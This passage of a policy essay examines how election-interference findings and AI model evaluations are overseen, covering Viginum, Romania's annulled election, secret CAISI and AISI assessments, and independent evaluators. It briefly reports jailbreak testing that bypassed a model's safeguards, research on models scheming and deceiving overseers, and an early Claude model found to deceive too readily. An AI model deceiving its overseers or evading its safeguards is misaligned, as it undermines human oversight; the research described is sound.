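Viginum's claims about effects were less well supported. It also investigated the Baku Initiative Group, an Azerbaijani organisation that supports independence movements in French territories. Brillant told the hearing that the fake accounts promoting the group got only a few dozen views, but that they had "probably" hardened the positions of some independence leaders. They may have, but those leaders had many other reasons to be angry with France.

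### After a finding

Viginum's job ends once it has described an operation. Brillant distinguished the clues it collects from the proof needed to blame a government, which is a matter for other services, including the intelligence agencies. The foreign ministry answers hostile propaganda, partly through an account on X called French Response. Platforms decide whether to remove accounts, and only a judge can decide whether interference spoiled an election.

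There is less separation at the top. The SGDSN coordinates this system, and Roche chaired the network that protected the municipal elections of March 2026. He told the hearing that he is a civil servant but that the cabinet appoints him, and he left open whether a more independent body should do this for the 2027 presidential election. He also co-chairs Inesia, France's institute for evaluating AI, where he is responsible for national security. If Inesia had to judge a manipulative chatbot, the official in charge of counter-disinformation would be helping to run the institute.

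During the municipal campaign the network published a bulletin every Friday. It found four or five large operations and warned the candidates before naming the operations in public. Platforms removed fake accounts faster than usual, partly, Roche thinks, because they feared public criticism. Such criticism is a form of pressure, but it is public, unlike the British emails to TikTok during the 2024 riots.

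Blaming a government is more contentious. Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing member, complained that officials had quickly tied one operation to Russia but had blamed nobody for operations against three candidates from his party. A newspaper had traced those operations to Israeli companies. Roche and Brillant replied that they already knew the Russian network well. They said linking an operation to a network can take six hours if the network is known and two and a half months if it is new. Their explanation is plausible, but the delay would also suit a government that didn't want to accuse a friendly country.

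The four conditions don't cover personal interests either. In September 2026 Boursorama's *A sept mois de la présidentielle, départ du patron de la lutte* (2026) reported that Brillant would leave in the autumn to start a counter-interference business with Havas, a communications group. Someone who plans to sell protection from interference has a reason to find a lot of it. This conflict of interest is not evidence that any of Viginum's findings were wrong.

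### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist, averaged about 5 percent in the polls before Romania's presidential election, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2024). On 24 November 2024 he won the first round, after his campaign had done unusually well on TikTok. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right liberal, in a runoff on 8 December.

Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. The Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the special telecommunications service and a security directorate of the interior ministry. The national defence council had met about them on 28 November, so the notes existed when the Court confirmed the result. On 6 December the Court unanimously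 annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". Iohannis stayed on after his term ended but resigned in February 2025, and Ilie Bolojan, the president of the Senate, served as interim president. Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

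### What the notes showed

According to Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, the Court concluded from the notes that Georgescu's supporters had promoted him online without the labels that Romanian law requires on election material. It also noted that he had declared a campaign budget of zero, which the notes contradicted. The Court said that the campaign had misused platforms' algorithms and that he had received "preferential treatment" on social media.

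Missing labels and undeclared money breach election law, and a court can confirm them with screenshots and bank records. "Preferential treatment" is much vaguer, because a popular candidate's videos would spread further even without it.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) points out that the Court did not explicitly mention foreign influence, though the Court did refer to Romania's sovereignty. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who had just lost in the first round, went further and said the result was "blatantly distorted due to Russia's interference", according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Gabriel Elefteriu, of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents offered "no concrete evidence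 of Russian interference". The Court's ruling doesn't establish that Russia was involved, though it may well have been, since it runs such campaigns elsewhere.

The evidence about votes was also thin. Dobrescu reports the Court's finding that online promotion "unduly influenced voter behaviour", but gives no estimate of how many votes it changed. The hidden campaign could explain the candidate's rise from 5 percent to first place, but so could bad polling, or voters who were fed up with the main parties and liked his videos.

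Lasconi, who would have been Georgescu's opponent, accused the Court of "trampling on democracy". She had lost her chance of becoming president, so she wasn't neutral, but she had no reason to protect Georgescu.

None of this proves that the annulment was wrong. A court needs some way to respond if a candidate spends a large sum and declares none of it. But Romanians had only the agencies' notes to go on, so they had little chance of checking whether that had happened.

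### The Venice Commission's guidance

The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, the continent's main human-rights organisation, on constitutional law. In its January 2025 report, the commission set out when a court may annul an election but declined to judge the Romanian decision itself. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human-rights group APADOR-CH, presents the report as finding that Romania violated democratic standards, which goes further than the commission did.

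Under the commission's test, clearly established facts must prove serious irregularities that could have changed the outcome. Requiring proof that they did change it would be "too high a hurdle", so "genuine and objective doubts" about the result are enough.

Some irregularities are easy to test this way. If officials lose 5,000 ballots and the winner is 3,000 votes ahead, the result could have been different. There is no comparable count of the votes changed by a misleading video, so the commission wants judges in these cases to be especially open about their methods and reasoning. A court that acts on its own initiative must show what evidence convinced it and give the affected candidates a chance to respond.

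The commission said that such decisions "must not be based solely on classified intelligence", because nobody could verify them. Such intelligence may serve only as context. Romania had declassified its notes, so it arguably kept to the letter of this guidance. But publishing an agency's conclusions doesn't reveal the material behind them, and the candidates had only two days to contest either.

The commission's position on political content was close to Brillant's. It doubted that a candidate's campaign statements could justify annulling an election, and preferred to ask who had paid and whether they had disclosed it. It added that success on social media is not in itself a sign of cheating.

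### The two cases compared

| | Viginum | Romania's annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Four conditions in a decree | A broad constitutional duty to oversee the election; the Court did not cite the detailed law on cancelling one |
| Evidence open to challenge | Mostly, through technical reports; blaming a state may depend on secret intelligence | Barely; the notes came out two days before the ruling |
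| Finding separate from sanction | Yes, though the SGDSN coordinates the system | Yes; the agencies reported and the Court decided |
| Outside review | The Cnil and an ethics committee; judges decide disputes over elections | No appeal at home; the Venice Commission gave only general guidance |

Romania did leave the sanction to a court rather than to the security agencies that made the finding, as happens when a police laboratory supplies fingerprint evidence. But a defendant can hire another expert to check the fingerprints, and the Romanian Court relied on the agencies' notes without any comparable test. The agencies therefore had great influence over a decision that was formally the Court's.

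Outside review didn't make up for this. APADOR-CH notes that Romanian courts refused to hear challenges to the annulment. Brussels Signal reports that the European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal. The Venice Commission points out that that court has not applied the right to free elections to presidential ones.

France does better in the other three rows, largely because its officials built the limits into the unit from the start. But Viginum has had an easier job. Few people saw the operations it found in the municipal elections, and if it had made a mistake, somebody would have lost a website or an account, not the presidency. Roche told the hearing that his main concern was to avoid "the Romanian situation", in which interference leads a judge to annul a presidential election. France's presidential election in April 2027 will be a much harder test of its rules.

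### From activity to effect

French officials are unusually frank about what they can't measure. Brillant said that people often mistake visibility, such as a million views, for impact, which means that somebody behaved differently. He knew of no reliable way to measure impact for a whole campaign. Viginum's scoring tool, Vigiscore, uses an operation's methods, its spread across platforms and its political context to estimate the risk of an impact, not the impact itself. Roche said that the SGDSN has neither the technical means nor the legal authority to say whether interference changed an election.

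Publicizing fakes can itself mislead people. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (August 2026) reported that pro-Russian fakes about three French politicians had received wide press coverage, although very few internet users had seen the originals. Many people may have heard of the smears only through warnings about them.

Judging a persuasive chatbot involves the same steps, from detecting its techniques to proving an effect. A randomised trial gives much stronger evidence of an effect than anything available in Romania, because an election has no control group. But a trial still doesn't show how the chatbot affected a real vote.

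Suppose the country votes to join the military alliance by a margin of 100,000, and a million voters had talked to a chatbot that favoured joining. In a trial, the chatbot moved a net 6 percent of people from no to yes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it changes the margin by two:

1,000,000 × 0.06 × 2 = 120,000

The apparent conclusion that the chatbot decided the referendum depends on how long its effect lasted and who used it. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the figure falls to 40,000, too few to change the result. If most of the chatbot's users already supported joining, it falls further. An agency could choose its assumptions according to whether it liked the result, and cite the same well-run experiment either way.

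Before a chatbot is released, there is no vote to examine, so an agency would have to predict the chatbot's effect. The Venice Commission can accept a possible effect on an election because it also requires proof of a serious irregularity, normally a breach of the law. A chatbot that openly argues for one side may not have broken any law. If an agency could restrict it just because it might swing a close vote, the agency could restrict any chatbot that argues well.

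## Whether secret evaluations can be overseen

Romanians at least got to read their security agencies' conclusions, though only two days before the Court acted on them. The American process for testing AI models' hacking skills is classified from the start, and a later process for testing persuasion could be modeled on it. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) noted that the June order also lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore never see the full assessment of its own model.

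### What outsiders can't check

If an agency announces, after a secret test, that a chatbot manipulates its users, nobody outside would know whether the test covered only topics on which the government has a strong view. The agency might also have chosen the threshold for failing after seeing the scores, which would let it fail one model and pass another that did almost as badly.

Error rates matter more than people tend to expect. In an invented example, a labelling program reads 1,000 of the chatbot's replies, of which 50 are manipulative. It catches 90 percent of those, or 45, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950, or 95. The agency then announces that 14 percent of the replies were manipulative, although the true figure is 5 percent and most of the flagged replies were not manipulative.

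Anyone who knows the program's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

Readers can do this without seeing any test questions, and it's hard to see how the two rates would help a propagandist. The calculation assumes that people agree on which replies are really manipulative. They often don't, so the agency would also have to say whose labels it used.

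The program can also make more errors for one developer than for its rivals. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 percent of one company's innocent replies but only 2 percent of another's, perhaps because the second chatbot writes more drily. It will then flag 14 percent of all the first chatbot's replies and about 6 percent of the second's, even though the two are equally manipulative.

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The White House had also blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced systems. Both decisions may have been sensible, but without public criteria, neither company can show that the government treated it worse than the other.

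Officials finished the framework for voluntary model reviews by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still hadn't seen the framework's details on the day of the first briefing for companies, and that the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish them.

### What publication would give away

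Some results, such as a recipe for anthrax, have to stay secret because they would help attackers. Testers also keep their questions secret because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. The Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 model was about as good at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unreleased software test. This test is probably fairer than a public one, but Z.ai can't rerun it.

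Agencies can safely disclose more about persuasion tests than about most other tests. The AI Security Institute seems to agree, since it describes its work on human influence in its research agenda but deliberately leaves out the details of its work on dangerous science. The table roughly sorts what an agency would hold after testing a chatbot.

| Material | Risk in publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
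|---|---|---|
| Definition of manipulation, and the threshold | Very little | Publish before testing |
| Error rates, sample sizes, labellers' instructions | Little | Publish with the result |
| Scores for named models | Commercial harm; sometimes a hint to attackers | Publish with the result, or soon after |
| Topics and prompts | Developers may train for them | Publish after use |
| Volunteers' conversations | Loss of privacy | Publish a sample, with identities removed |
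| A model retrained to persuade, or a list of the easiest people to sway | Direct help to a propagandist | Show to cleared reviewers |
| Intelligence about a hostile campaign | Exposure of sources | Publish a summary; show the rest to cleared reviewers |
| Working cyberattacks or recipes for weapons | Direct help to an attacker | Keep secret |

Governments sometimes argue that the criteria themselves must stay secret because hostile states would learn to evade them. This argument is reasonable for a counter-disinformation unit, whose targets can reword their posts in minutes, but much weaker for a test of chatbots. If a developer stops hiding sponsors after learning that this counts as manipulation, publishing the criteria has reduced manipulation.

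### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on cyber capabilities, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. At the time, fears were growing that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

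Fear of misuse is a good reason to keep an attack program out of a report, but it doesn't justify stopping the reports, which mostly consist of scores. There was also a dispute over agencies' responsibilities. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, while some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

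On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the two men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. There seems to have been no public reply.

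The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the government was hard to trust with AI risks at all because it had gutted agencies and was open to influence from outside interests. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt and to explain why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

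### What came out afterwards

The halt didn't last, at least for Chinese models. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter (CAISI, 2026).

The full assessment is a fairly good model of disclosure. It names the American models that CAISI used for comparison and gives a margin of error for nearly every score. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. CAISI also described its private tests without releasing them. One consists of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, which the testers repeat using publicly known tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

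UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The paper doesn't name those models, so readers can't tell which American companies made the more dangerous products.

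This second report shows how publishing scores lets outsiders notice discrepancies. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, up from 21.4 percent in CAISI's earlier report, and the difference is larger than the earlier report's margin of error. The difference matters little, and the testers may have run the model differently, but outsiders couldn't have asked about it if both scores had been secret.

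CAISI published its assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. They may well be right, but if CAISI had not published its assessment, a competitor would have been one of the public's main sources on how dangerous the model was.

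The US centre for AI safety still publishes research, but not verdicts on American models. Besides the three assessments, NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring the extra help that AI gives people, which is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore went too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

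### Verdicts on foreign models

All three models that CAISI publicly assessed after the halt were Chinese, as were the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in its main public assessments the year before. The pattern predates the June instruction, so the instruction can't have caused it. The centre's last well-known public tests of American models date from late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute and tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with its British counterpart.

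There are innocent explanations. The president's AI plan told CAISI to assess Chinese models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model without the company's permission, but CAISI sees unreleased American models through voluntary agreements, which a developer might end after an embarrassing report. The reports also include American models for comparison, and a score of 57.2 on a test of building attacks isn't flattering on safety.

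Still, the US government now regularly tells the public what is wrong with Chinese products and rarely does the same for American ones. It could publish more, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by name and reported results on 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Publishing is easier for Britain because it has less of an AI industry to protect than the United States does, but AISI also depends on the goodwill of American companies, which lend it models like OpenAI's.

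Selective publication would matter more for persuasion. If a government published only its findings about foreign chatbots, however accurate, voters would hear that Chinese models manipulate people and nothing about domestic ones, even if the tests had found them equally bad.

CAISI's political test of Chinese models is a small example of how secrecy hinders oversight. The centre dropped its scores for Communist Party talking points from its public reports before the June halt. Khanna wants to know whether it will test for propaganda in future, and complains of a "refusal to publish" such findings. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI still runs the test and withholds the results, or has stopped running it. Both people worried about Chinese propaganda and people who think the test is biased would want to know.

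### The move towards the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited the two to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

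Two former officials, who wanted to stay anonymous, told the Associated Press that by 8 November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether the three officials have formally changed jobs, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre was already in a weak position to resist. Collin Burns lost the job of director in April after four days, his successor Chris Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Some people think being closer to the president would bring it more money and attention, which is possible. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings the AI industry dislikes.

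Both could happen. Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports in June and would now supervise some of the people who write them. Kratsios, however, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). By then, the House science committee had unanimously passed a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if Congress also required the centre to publish.

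In the same month as the planned move, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI tsar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. CAISSI is still a civilian body inside NIST, but the country's top intelligence official now helps lead the policy it serves, and his job includes promoting the technology.

### Britain's overseers

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can see secret material, oversees GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 under the Justice and Security Act 2013. It can oversee other security work only if an agreement with the prime minister covers it, and that agreement has traditionally named particular teams, such as Defence Intelligence. The agreement didn't name AISI or the counter-disinformation unit while they belonged to the science department, and the committee complained for years that security work was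 moving to departments it couldn't examine.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office doesn't by itself bring it under the committee's oversight, because the agreement covers only particular parts of that department. If GCHQ and AISI tested a persuasive chatbot together, the committee could question GCHQ about its share of the work but might have no right to question AISI about the rest. An ordinary select committee could question AISI but wouldn't normally see the classified part. The prime minister and the committee could fix this without a new law by adding AISI to the agreement, and they could also add the planned National Centre for Information Defence. The prime minister can still keep sensitive passages out of the committee's public reports.

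The Information Commissioner has a different power, which is to decide whether public bodies may refuse requests for information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) concerns a request for the counter-disinformation unit's election reports from one week of June 2024, and for the number of posts it had referred to platforms that month. The department said the unit had written no reports of its own that week, and that it had deleted all but one of those from a contractor, Crisp Thinking, in line with its usual policy. It refused to release the surviving report or the monthly number, citing national security, but said the unit had made 180 referrals in all of 2024.

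The department had told the requester that it couldn't redact the report safely. Once the Commissioner was investigating, it redacted the report and released it. It also released the number for June, which was ten, though it had argued that such figures could help hostile states judge Britain's priorities. This suggests that departments claim secrecy rather freely when nobody is checking, and that an outsider with access can make them reconsider.

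The Commissioner read the whole report and agreed that the remaining redactions were justified. Some of the department's reasons were good, such as protecting the methods it used to spot suspected foreign interference. But the department also said that platforms might cooperate less if disclosure caused a "public backlash", which is close to saying that people might object if they knew.

Even a well-run appeal of this kind decides only whether a document may stay secret. The Commissioner doesn't rule on whether the judgements in it were right and can't bring back deleted reports. GCHQ is outside the freedom-of-information law, so if it did the testing, no such appeal would be possible.

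### The American board and the European exclusion

In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent and can read classified files, which would help it oversee secret evaluations, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. Only one of its five seats was still filled, and the board needs three members to open new investigations or issue reports as a board. One of those removed was Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who had reviewed the NSA's suspect encryption algorithm for NIST. A trial judge ruled in May 2025 that removing Felten and a colleague was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

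Even with its quorum restored, the board would have little authority to review a test of how chatbots affect voters, because Congress set it up to review measures against terrorism. The intelligence committees in Congress can examine the NSA's classified work, but NIST answers mainly to the science and commerce committees. If the NSA and NIST worked on a test together, neither group of committees might properly oversee it, and a similar gap could arise in Britain.

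The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. Testing by a spy agency doesn't exempt a company's chatbot, though. If the chatbot is on sale to the public, the Act's ban on manipulative systems still applies.

The exclusion protects the agency's own tools. An intelligence service could run a manipulative chatbot against foreign targets without breaking Article 5. It could also use a secret program to label other people's messages as manipulative, and nobody could use the Act to demand the program's error rate. If the service lent the program to a culture ministry for ordinary monitoring, the exclusion would not cover that use. National courts and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply in either case, but someone has to know about the program before they can complain.

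### Remedies that could work

Outside reviewers with security clearances are the most useful remedy, if they can rerun parts of a test rather than only read the agency's account of it. They would pick flagged replies at random, hide which company's chatbot wrote them, and label them again. With 400 replies, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. A few people could do this in a few days. They could then publish that figure, and whether the agency had applied the same threshold to every developer, while keeping the replies secret.

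Jonathan Hall's job as reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws is a decent precedent for overseeing secret evaluations, since he reads secret material and publishes his conclusions. Choosing the reviewers is difficult because people with both the clearance and the expertise have often worked for the agencies or hope to. A parliamentary committee should therefore appoint the reviewers, who should be free to say publicly that they disagree with a finding even when secrecy prevents them from explaining why.

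Delayed publication suits results that are dangerous for only a while. CAISI took nine days to release its GLM-5.2 assessment. In an analysis of open-weight models' cyber skills, the AI Security Institute cited results from internal tests it had run the year before. The delay needs a fixed limit, though, or officials can extend it whenever a result is awkward. Delay is also less suitable for results about persuasion. If an agency restricts a chatbot three weeks before the referendum on the military alliance and explains itself three months later, the explanation comes too late for the voters. In that case, the agency should either publish at once or not restrict the chatbot until it can publish.

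Testers can publish their methods while keeping the questions secret, as CAISI does with its private tests. An agency can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before testing, to show that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it would change if even one word were altered. When the agency retires the questions and releases them, anyone can check that they produce the same code.

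Persuasion tests could often work without secret questions. An agency could publish a list of 700 political topics, wait until the developer had handed over its model, and then draw 50 topics at random in front of witnesses. A developer that trained its chatbot to behave well on all 700 would have done most of what the agency wanted. The random draw would also stop officials from picking the topics that embarrassed the government.

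A right of reply would let developers catch a different kind of mistake. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without an instruction that Z.ai recommends, so a tester who didn't know about the instruction would have underrated the model. CAISI's report prints Z.ai's claims next to its own results, but those claims came from Z.ai's launch announcement and were not a response to CAISI's findings. A proper right of reply would give the developer the draft, the conversations behind it and perhaps two weeks to respond, and the published report would include the response.

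Developers won't always comment on a draft evaluation, since some would rather retrain a chatbot quietly than argue with the government, and users aren't given the draft. The agency should therefore have to publish both the score and the change it asked for, so that a campaigner on the losing side can test the old chatbot against the new one.

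## Whether independent evaluators and academic institutes would judge better

Reviewers with security clearance and fixed publication dates would make a security agency's persuasion tests easier to trust, but a government could also give the tests to another organisation. AI developers already test their own models, and a few non-profit groups specialise in testing other people's. Universities have run experiments on persuasion for decades, and the EU has a regulator with legal powers over the companies. None of them is neutral, because each could lose something from an awkward result, though what they could lose varies.

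### Developers and their own thresholds

A developer can test its model at any stage, with the safeguards switched off, without asking permission. But it loses money if the model fails, and it writes its own rules. OpenAI and Google changed their rules on persuasion in 2025, in opposite directions.

OpenAI's rules on persuasion were strict at first. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and could not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post on the later changes, says "critical" persuasion meant being able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written arguments as only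 just "medium".

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but cites only the definition of severe harm.

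The referendum on the military alliance suggests that OpenAI applied its criteria correctly. A chatbot could plausibly swing the vote, and researchers can measure shifts in opinion. The danger is arguably new too, since no propagandist in 2021 could hold a million conversations at once. But changing voters' minds about a treaty doesn't directly kill anyone. The weakness is in the criteria, which measure harm by deaths and financial losses and so leave out almost any damage to a country's politics. OpenAI had a conflict of interest in choosing them, because it sells a product that does better when people find it convincing, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for the change.

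OpenAI still banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and kept looking for influence operations among its users. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a subject for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), took a more neutral view of the change, as a possible shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

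OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. The framework again covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

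People run influence operations with a model, often through many accounts, so no laboratory test would have revealed the Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI found in its own records. But monitoring customers for misuse won't catch a chatbot that steers ordinary users without anybody asking it to. Monitoring also starts after the product is released, and only OpenAI can see the records.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its rules in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this would reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google doesn't say how many points of change on an opinion scale would count as substantial. In April 2026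 it introduced lower warning levels for weapons and for AI research, but not for manipulation.

Google's framework also lets the company reason that releasing a manipulative model adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, even though the reasoning makes sense for each company alone. OpenAI has a similar rule for the dangers it tracks, but it promises to announce publicly when it uses the rule and to stay more careful than the rival.

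Google has published everything needed to repeat its human experiments, according to King, and it used the same methods to test Gemini 3 Pro. An outside team could therefore check whether Google tested its own models too leniently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows that xAI also assesses its models for harmful manipulation. A government would be foolish to ignore developers' tests, but a company that can remove persuasion from its list in a revision shouldn't have the final say on whether its chatbot is too persuasive.

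### Auditors whom developers hire

American policy now relies heavily on outside auditors. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

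Stan also reports that the dates came out of a meeting with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. So even this private arrangement involves the country's top intelligence official.

An auditor who works for the developer has an obvious reason to please it. There is a less obvious problem that would remain even if every auditor were honest. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points, the limit is 9, and each auditor's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. About 31 percent of honest estimates will fall below 9 by luck, so a single auditor would probably fail the chatbot. If the developer hires five auditors separately and publishes only the result it likes best, the chance that at least one of them passes the chatbot is

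1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

Few companies would commission five audits at once, but over several years they would learn which auditors tend to report low numbers, which would have much the same effect. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, or by making companies register each audit before it starts and publish the result.

In a September letter to the Senate, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently", under standards that the government sets. That would deal with companies that refuse an audit or write their own rules, but it wouldn't supply people who know how to do audits. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

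### Non-profit evaluators

The best-known non-profit evaluators mostly test for dangers other than manipulation. METR, in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while deceiving the people in charge of it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on standards for audits and doesn't intend to carry them out itself.

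None of the three seems to have a public programme that measures how chatbots change people's opinions. Apollo comes closest, but lying to a developer about a deleted file is quite different from changing a voter's mind. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, has tested persuasion directly. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model talks to another that is playing a user, on subjects that include conspiracy theories and violence, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade the second. This is an inexpensive way to measure propensity, but it can't measure efficacy because it doesn't involve human volunteers.

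METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations, though companies give it access to their models. Apollo has combined grants with commercial work. AVERI had raised about $7.5 million by its launch. These arrangements are better than having a company pay for the evaluation of its own models, but the evaluators still depend on developers for early access. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of the text. METR deserves credit for saying so, and other evaluators presumably sign agreements without disclosing them.

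Candid results are sometimes published despite this. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release, though Apollo had no power to require the publication or the fix.

An evaluator without an agreement is in a weaker position. Most developers' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which testers often need to do, and a company can close a tester's account. In 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. A government could write that promise into law fairly cheaply, and it would help universities too.

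These groups are also small, and their people know the developers well. Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both worked at OpenAI. That experience is partly why they are good at this work, but it also gives them the same sort of conflict of interest that Adam Beaumont had when he moved from GCHQ to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and back.

### What universities do well

Universities are better prepared to test persuasion than other AI risks. They have psychologists, survey statisticians and ethics committees, and they normally publish their methods. They rarely get access to models before release, but this matters less for testing persuasion than for testing hacking.

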